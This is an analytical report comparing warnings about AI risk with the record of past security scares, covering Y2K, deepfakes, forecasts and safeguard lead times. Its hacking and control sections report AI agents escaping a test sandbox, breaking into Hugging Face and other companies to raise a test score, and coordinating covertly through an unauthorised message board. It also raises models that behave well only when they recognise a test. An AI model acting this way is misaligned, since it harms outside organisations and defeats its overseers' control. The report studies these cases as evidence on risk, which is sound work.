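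They found the first step unsupported. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. On the second step, they noted that academics, politicians and charities had also signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March letter, so they are not neutral either.

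The objection that these warnings are a sales pitch is weaker than it sounds, because a motive for raising alarm is a reason to check a warning, not evidence that it is false. Security vendors profited from warning about ransomware, and ransomware was a real threat. The more serious worry is that companies that help write the rules will shape them for their own benefit, which could happen even if the risk is as grave as they claim.

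### Resilience instead of drastic prevention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of what both camps assume. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt even good tools slowly. They think estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy.

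They would put resilience first, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, a model that writes an email has no information about whether the sender is a criminal, so they would rely mainly on mail filters and browsers to stop phishing. They also think automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders, which is a reason to spread them. They oppose drastic prevention, such as letting only a few companies develop powerful AI, partly because a fault in one company's system would then affect everybody.

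Much of this would be worth doing whichever forecast is right. But resilience suits harms that people can recover from, such as the NotPetya cyberattack, after which Maersk could reinstall its computers, and offers little against irreversible ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that drastic measures are certain to do harm, and would do it to guard against a danger they consider speculative. So their disagreement with the letter's signatories rests on two forecasts: how quickly AI will take over important work, and whether people could correct a serious mistake in time.

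### An experiment on the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in Britain and the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic risk, a second read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

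Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated, from 1 to 10, how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter. If the critics were right about public opinion, people who had read about extinction would rate present harms lower. The table shows how much those headlines changed the average rating.

| What people rated | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
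|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one result suggests distraction, the fall of 0.42 in May. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will appear significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). It did not recur in the larger June study. A calculation from the published figures suggests that the June result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Participants also consistently rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

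This is good evidence that reading such headlines does not push present harms out of people's minds. But participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, which is very different from years of news coverage. More importantly, the experiments measured opinions, whereas many critics worry about rankings, as reflected in which bills legislators write, which research gets grants and whom ministers invite to meetings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave those questions open. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

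Other evidence suggests that extinction warnings have had too little effect on the public to distract it much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting campaigns, while concern rose when people heard about jobs, relationships or mental health. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that different fears about AI reinforce one another. In the February results, extinction headlines also raised concern about present harms, which fits that idea, but in June the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance.

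### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, for a tournament on threats to humanity. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results on four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and domain experts 8.6 per cent. Across all four measures, the average chances the two groups gave were 9.7 and 24.6 per cent respectively.

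The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

Later forecasts covered shorter periods, and most were still too low.

| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2025 | 421 people in an online survey | 40% | 40.7% |
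| Score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, at the end of 2025 | The same survey | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | The same survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | Benjamin Todd, in 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of skilled human work, at the end of 2026 | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
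| AI solves an open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

The first three rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Most of the 421 forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030 or soon after, and three-quarters thought the chance of it ending extremely badly was above 10 per cent, yet they predicted only half the actual revenue. The expert panel's figure is from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The longest such task was 1.5 hours when the panel made its forecast, and a new model almost reached the year-end figure before the survey closed.

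The other two rows are from Todd (2026), *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, and had published forecasts that were bolder than most but still underestimated the pace of progress. Todd attributes this to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. Todd also did not fully recognise that going from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark tends to be as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

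Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and not by much. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd, since only one of five settled predictions came true. But it lists the most prominent public claims, such as Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Such a list overrepresents overstatements, just as histories of security overrepresent disasters. Some of the failed predictions also had very tight deadlines, and by Todd's rule of thumb they were more late than wrong.

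Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish what models can do from how fast organisations adopt them. The almost fivefold growth in revenue in 2025 is evidence against their view.

### GPT-2 and the election deepfakes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly fluent paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the delay an experiment and released progressively larger versions. That August two students who had replicated the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing put their version online, and no surge in fake text followed. OpenAI released its full version in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

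The warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm. This case is easier to judge than most because anybody could have misused the technology from August, once the students' copy was available. Still, acting on the warning sacrificed little, since it delayed only one model by nine months. The warning was also reasonable, though early, for this kind of system. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that hacking groups linked to four governments had been using much better models, partly to draft phishing messages.

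The second warning got far more attention. In January 2024, with elections coming in countries that hold about half the world's people, the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, largely because of AI. Within days, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in a computer-generated copy of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant responsible $6 million.

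Little else happened as forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI-made content from that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around the main elections. Both sources have a stake in the answer, and fact-checkers miss fakes that are convincing enough. Nobody has measured how many votes the AI content changed.

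The preparedness paradox could explain part of the calm. OpenAI refused about 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But one company's refusals cannot have been the main reason, because free image generators without such limits were already available. Forecasters correctly predicted the technology but overestimated demand for it, since a propagandist who can put a false caption on a real photograph has little need for a deepfake.

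Meanwhile, deepfakes were doing measurable harm in another way. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 96 per cent of the deepfake videos it could locate online were pornographic, and these almost always showed women who had not consented. The United States did not pass a federal law against publishing such images until 2025. This warning was neglected, and it is a better example of speculative fears distracting from present harm than most critics offer, although those fears were about upcoming elections, not extinction.

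### Hacking by AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 researchers, was more accurate in its warning about hacking. The researchers considered what might be plausible within about five years, and expected AI to automate work that needed skilled people, such as finding software flaws. Their forecast was roughly two years too early. At the final of a US military research contest in August 2025, AI systems found 86 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted, up from 37 per cent a year before. They also found 18 real flaws. In November Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. By mid-2026 security teams needed help sorting through the flaws that AI was finding, and AI had begun to weaken the cryptography in everyday use.

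On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that act on a computer without step-by-step instructions, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents hacked at least two companies, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the cloud provider Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a test of hacking ability.

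METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying more to learn how the scoring worked than to steal the answers. OpenAI paused training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

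The incident closely matches an old argument about AI that Swoboda and colleagues lay out. People struggle to specify what they want, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Whatever goal a system has, more resources and information will usually help it, so the system may pursue them unasked. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but the agents pursued a high score, and breaking into a stranger's computers was a useful step towards one.

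The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, calls it a "major warning shot". Researchers had described this kind of failure for years, so it was foreseeable, but its timing and form still surprised a specialist. It would have been hard to say before July how much money to spend on preventing it, but a laboratory that runs hundreds of agents together now has no excuse for treating escape as speculative.

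The agents did not cause anything like the loss of control in the extinction scenarios. People at OpenAI noticed, stopped the work and brought in outsiders. No one has reported losses anywhere near NotPetya's.

### Risks that have never occurred

The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether the people who forecast AI's abilities best could also be trusted on extinction. The median domain expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The experts were also less wrong about AI progress. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared individuals across all 38 questions, it found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about any long-term risk. Most of those questions were about other subjects, such as energy and weapons, so this result is weak evidence for or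 against the experts' higher estimate.

As with the forecasts of a cyber catastrophe, the absence of a catastrophe since then is weak evidence about which forecast is better. The experts' forecast implies a 97 per cent chance that AI will not cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters' implies a 99.6 per cent chance, so even reaching 2100 without such an extinction would barely favour one forecast over the other.

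If the danger from AI is real, fast progress in its abilities means that defences would have to be ready sooner. Progress cannot show that a more capable system will turn against people, or that people would fail to stop it, though both camps sometimes read too much into it.

The failed warnings are also a poor guide to the risk of extinction from AI. Election deepfakes did little because propagandists had cheaper methods, so the harm depended on what people wanted to do. Extinction through AI that escapes human control would not require anyone to want it. In that respect it is more like the Hugging Face break-in than like deepfakes, but the break-in is a single case, and people contained it.

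Forecasts of smaller events would be easier to check. Someone who believes that AI will escape control should be able to give a probability that, by a stated date, agents will keep running for a week after their developers try to shut them down, or will copy themselves to computers the developers cannot reach. The tournament's next large batch of questions, which will be resolved in 2030, includes how many health emergencies have caused at least 10,000 deaths and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early writer on extinction risk from AI, thinks that AI has matched human abilities in general. Superforecasters put the chance that he will at 1 per cent, and domain experts put it at 9 per cent.

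## Testing claims of urgency about AI against the security record

Commentators have used the Year 2000 problem to argue for opposite conclusions about AI. The columnist Peggy Noonan's *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It’s Real* (2023) urged people to focus on AI "as if this is Y2K, only real". *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* (Willies, 2026) grants that the date fault was real, but argues that fear of it set off a spending frenzy and that companies are now using fear of AI in the same way.

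*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a programmer's post on LessWrong, takes a hopeful lesson from Martyn Thomas's account of the Y2K repairs, treating them as a rehearsal for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The post also explains why the date fault was an easier problem. Once a bank had repaired its programs, they stayed repaired, because no opponent was looking for new ways to break them. The work also had an end date, and people could test for the fault by setting a clock forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in mid-1997, nobody could get in or out of the building. There is no equivalent test for how an AI system that does not exist yet will behave.

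The comparison with Y2K works better for software flaws. In April, when AI tools were finding serious flaws almost daily, Dash (2026) wrote in *Y2K 2.0* that organisations everywhere would again have to update their systems at once, this time without knowing which systems were faulty or when the deadline would come. Blessing agrees in *Every Day is Y2K* that such AI presents "a condition" rather than a date, since each new model will find more flaws. Blessing prepared the BBC's systems in the Americas for 2000 and now writes for an advisory firm.

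Software flaws at least have a known kind of repair. But a Y2K date fault in a forgotten computer usually did little harm, whereas attackers look for forgotten computers. Repairing 99 per cent of systems was close to success in 1999, but it may not be enough against an intruder who needs only one unrepaired system. Dash also credits the engineers with protecting everybody in 2000, which is probably right about banks and tax offices and wrong about most small firms.

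The comparison with Y2K is much weaker for AI that might escape human control. Bryan (2026), in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, points out that the Y2K bug had a tedious but known fix, while alignment has no known fix. Nobody wanted the bug, but millions of people are trying to make AI more powerful. Consultants stopped earning money from Y2K once the date passed, whereas a company can keep selling both superintelligence and the fear of it.

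Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, would rather people remembered how the Year 2000 problem began. Two-digit years became part of American data standards, and the computer scientist Robert Bemer advised "extreme caution" about them in 1971, to little effect. Loeb wonders which harmless-looking standards for AI in banking or telephone networks will cause trouble in thirty years. This is a good question about a kind of harm that both sides of the extinction debate tend to overlook, though it doesn't establish a deadline for action.

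### Six questions from the episodes

Anyone who compares AI with a single episode chooses the lesson by choosing the episode. Questions drawn from several are harder to rig.

| Question | Episode behind it |
|---|---|
| Does the warning include a date or a lead time? | Spam, where the repair took longer with every new user and nobody had said by when it had to start |
| Which ingredient is still missing, and would people see it arrive? | Ransomware, which lacked a safe way to collect money until Bitcoin |
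| Could people repair the harm afterwards? | Post-quantum cryptography, because nobody can make a recorded message secret again |
| Would the preparation help if the threat never came? | Post-quantum cryptography again, which turned out to be useful against weaknesses that AI found |
| Who gains from the warning? | The Year 2000 problem, where suppliers sold needless replacements and managers feared blame for doing too little |
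| What observation would lower the priority? | Catastrophic cyberattack, a forecast that no quiet year could refute |

A single answer can decide whether a cheap measure is worth taking, so the answers do not add up to a score. The hospital's $20,000 software update, for example, was worth buying even at a 1 per cent chance of a suitable quantum computer.

### The August 2026 letter about AI-enabled attacks

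On 27 August 2026 more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Visa, published OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They expected AI-enabled attacks to become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months and wanted every organisation to treat defence as an emergency that outranks everything except critical business operations. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) noted that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and announced no specific investments.

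"In the coming months" is closer to a date than anything Panetta offered in 2012, but the signatories gave no lead time. Research on patching allows a rough estimate. Companies fix about 16 per cent of their open flaws in a month, so at that pace an organisation would still have 35 per cent of its August flaws six months later, plus the new ones. A window of months is therefore shorter than the usual lead time, and the signatories had reason to ask for speed.

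Choosing the right flaws to fix would help more than fixing flaws faster. Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) scores are a good guide to which old flaws attackers will try, but they are much worse for new flaws. Cheap AI may also lead criminals to try flaws they used to ignore.

Ransomware spread once criminals had a payment method that no company could shut off. The equivalent for AI hacking is a capable model that no company can shut off, and such models had already been released. An AI firm can close a criminal's account, but it can't cut off a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that two Chinese models of this kind, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, had abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. The makers of GLM and Kimi published them openly, so anyone could see the release.

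Some of the harm had already happened. Axios mentions an attack on American water systems that apparently used an AI-generated script. According to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026), OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions in their attack on Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during a test. The last two were accidents by signatories of the letter, so they are good evidence of what the models can do but not of how much criminals are doing with them.

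Most organisations can restore their computers after an attack, as Maersk did, but they cannot take back stolen records, and a long outage at a hospital can kill patients. The main reason to support the letter is that nearly everything on its list is worth doing anyway, since weak logins, excessive permissions and unpatched software already let in ordinary criminals, including the gang that shut down Colonial Pipeline.

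Many of the signatories sell the kind of cyber defence they asked governments to fund, and some make the AI tools they want hospitals and water utilities to have. They also asked AI companies for "significant funding" for defenders with small budgets, so the letter is not only a sales pitch. But OpenAI had an inexpensive defence within its own control. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the company had admitted the day before that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack of Hugging Face.

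The letter's signatories did not say what evidence would let an organisation stand down. The measures they proposed, such as how quickly defenders contain attacks, track the defence and not the threat. Public counts of ransomware victims and exploited flaws cannot show whether the emergency is over either, because both were rising before the letter and neither separates out attacks that used AI. A checkable criterion might be that the emergency is over if investigators find that AI did most of the work in fewer than one in ten serious break-ins by August 2027.

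Given these answers, the repairs deserve a high ranking now, whatever one thinks of the forecast. Ranking them above almost everything else indefinitely is harder to defend, because even the Year 2000 work, which had a fixed deadline, pushed aside years of other projects at American agencies, including security projects.

### Whether control has to come before capability

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) had already warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems and said that safety research was lagging.

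The argument for urgency depends on some steps being irreversible. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls these steps "one-way doors" and counts among them autonomous agents that act without alignment. If such agents would resist repair, fix on failure is unreliable and safeguards must come first. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise in *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

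It is less clear what is missing from the AI threat, or whether outsiders would see it arrive. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) divides the argument for extinction into three steps: an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment. There are early signs of AI improving AI. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped to tune the computers it runs on and made part of their work more than 20 per cent faster. The July 2026 employees' letter, which thezvi reprints, states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. But this work happens inside a few companies, so outsiders would probably learn about an intelligence explosion from a press release, whereas anyone could have watched strangers pay each other in Bitcoin on Silk Road.

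Some of the preparation would be useful even if the feared danger isn't real, because watching agents closely, sealing off test environments and letting outsiders inspect models all help against failures like the Hugging Face break-in. A ban, by contrast, is worthwhile only if the danger is real, and it would postpone the medical advances that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives as his reason for entering the field.

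Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) recommends keeping restrictions narrow and aimed at specific measurable risks, not hypothetical ones. That rule would have worked well for embedded chips in 1999, when tests showed that the Y2K bug would cause very few to fail. But it would have been a poor guide for encryption in 2016, when nobody could measure the danger from quantum computers able to break it because none existed.

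People who suspect a commercial motive usually point to Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown can benefit the leader. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day in November when Amodei set out his legislative plan, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The suspicion fits the Future of Life Institute less well, because it is a charity that does not sell AI.

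The claim about control is weakest on the last question. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that such claims cannot be proven wrong. They have a stake too, since they published it on the website of Mechanize, whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the idea that only empirical evidence counts, which is fair, since a plan can be bad before anyone tries it. But Herley's point about passwords applies here. An escape can show that a safeguard was not enough, but no number of years without one can show that it was unnecessary.

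Developers could still say in advance what would reassure them, such as several generations of stronger models each taking fewer unauthorised actions than the last in tests run by outsiders. This would justify lowering the priority but not dropping it, because a model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Companies should also record what their safeguards stop. The LessWrong post *Trust is gone* predicts that the preparedness paradox will affect AI too, with the public treating successful precautions as a waste and the companies' warnings as marketing.

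### Years to build safeguards and years until someone needs them

Mosca's inequality compares the time needed to introduce new encryption with the time until a machine can break the old kind. A similar comparison, which is this report's adaptation and not Mosca's, works for AI. Let *d* be the years it takes to develop a safeguard, *a* the years it takes for everyone building advanced AI to adopt it, and *z* the years until much more capable AI exists. The safeguard comes too late if *d + a > z*. Mosca's *x*, the years that data must stay secret, is not needed because a future AI system cannot harm people today in the way that a future codebreaker can read today's messages.

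Published values of *z* differ widely. In early 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential* gives his estimate as "just a few years". Todd estimates that developments company leaders expect within six months have taken up to three times as long. Applying the same factor to Amodei's two years moves the date from early 2028 to early 2032, though it is a guess that the factor holds over so long a period. Narayanan and Kapoor think in terms of decades but gave no date for any particular ability, so 2046 represents their view below.

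The security record offers three very different examples of *d + a*. A company can change its own rules in weeks. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Laws take longer. Congress took two and a half years to get from its first hearing on the Year 2000 problem to its law protecting companies' disclosures. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. The slowest example is a new technical method that everybody has to install. The post-quantum cryptography competition started in 2016, and the American deadline for key exchange in the most important systems is 2030, fourteen years later.

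| Safeguard begun in December 2026 | Ready | If powerful AI arrives in early 2028 | In early 2032 | In 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own waiting period | Early 2027 | In time | In time | In time |
| A law binding all American developers | Mid-2029 | Late | In time | In time |
| A new technical method, adopted everywhere | End of 2040 | Late | Late | In time |

The bottom row may be too pessimistic, because research on control is already under way. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, and fourteen years from then is 2030, too late for the shortest forecast but in time for the middle one. The amount of work already done therefore matters as much as the forecast, and nobody knows how much that is. In 2016 cryptographers could at least say what a finished method would have to do and attack one another's attempts. AI may also shorten *d*, just as automated tools cut the cost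 of Year 2000 repairs. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic uses Claude to speed up its safety research. But the same models also speed up the research that brings *z* closer.

Even when a safeguard will be late, delaying it by a year matters only if powerful AI arrives at about the time the safeguard would be ready. If the AI arrives in 2028, it makes no difference whether a fourteen-year programme starts this year or next, and the money would do more good limiting the damage. If it arrives in 2046, the programme can wait about five years. Assuming arrival is equally likely in every year from 2028 to 2046, each year of delay lowers the chance of being ready in time by about five percentage points, close to the four or five points that a year adds to the risk from quantum computers.

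With AI, people can also change *z*, the time until the threat arrives, because those who warn about AI are often the ones building it. A bank worried about quantum computers cannot slow a rival government's work on one. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman told a podcast that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt, Axios reported. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build the next. With two new models a year, 90-day waits would stretch two years of progress to about three at most, while Anthropic's own 14-day wait would add about two months. Either delay would do far more to help a law arrive in time than to help a fourteen-year programme finish in time.

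Slowing everybody down would also take time to prepare, because the tools that the July letter's signatories asked for do not exist yet, according to SiliconANGLE. That lead time is the best argument for their request, and building the tools would not commit anyone to a slowdown.

### Where the record is a poor guide

Six episodes are a small sample, and all six are famous. *Please someone make a dataset*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested spending up to $20,000 on a list of past technology scares. The list would record whether the people who gave each warning were also building the technology and whether their claims stood up to scrutiny at the time, and it would be cheap relative to the questions it could settle.

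The six questions also come from the episodes they explain, so they would be expected to fit those episodes. Election deepfakes are a fairer test. In January 2024 the technology was free, so attackers had everything they needed, and elections had fixed dates. The questions would have ranked the threat high, but it did little measurable harm because propagandists had easier methods. A seventh question should therefore be whether attackers already have a method that works as well. Most criminals do, since stolen passwords still get them into most places. AI probably adds most where skill was scarce. Axios reports that AI has drastically cut the time hackers need to learn how a water plant's machinery works.

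The attackers in the record are nearly all people, and most wanted money. Spammers depended on banks that could drop them, and ransomware gangs earn less when victims refuse to pay. An AI system that escaped control might depend on nothing that a bank or a police force could cut off. The Year 2000 fault had no intentions, so it is also a poor guide to such a system. The remaining cases, the Hugging Face break-in and similar accidents in testing, are too few and too recent to show how such a system would respond to a determined defence.

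People also had a second chance in every episode. Ukraine's engineers drove to the substations, Maersk reinstalled its computers, and cryptographers broke SIKE before anyone depended on it alone. The dataset post adds that if an earlier prediction of doom had been right, nobody would be here to count it. The record therefore cannot include the kind of AI failure that worries people most, and its reassuring average is little evidence about the risk of one.

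On its own, this objection would justify too much. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Assume that safeguards would remove the whole risk if they were ready in time, and that a year's delay lowers the chance of that by 5 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss from the delay is 12 million lives on the experts' estimate and 1.5 million on the superforecasters'. Either number would justify far more research than anyone now funds. But the same calculation would justify spending on any catastrophe to which somebody had assigned a 0.38 per cent chance, including many that nobody should prepare for. The estimate needs support from observed evidence, and the best candidate so far is a single attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and at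 least one other company.
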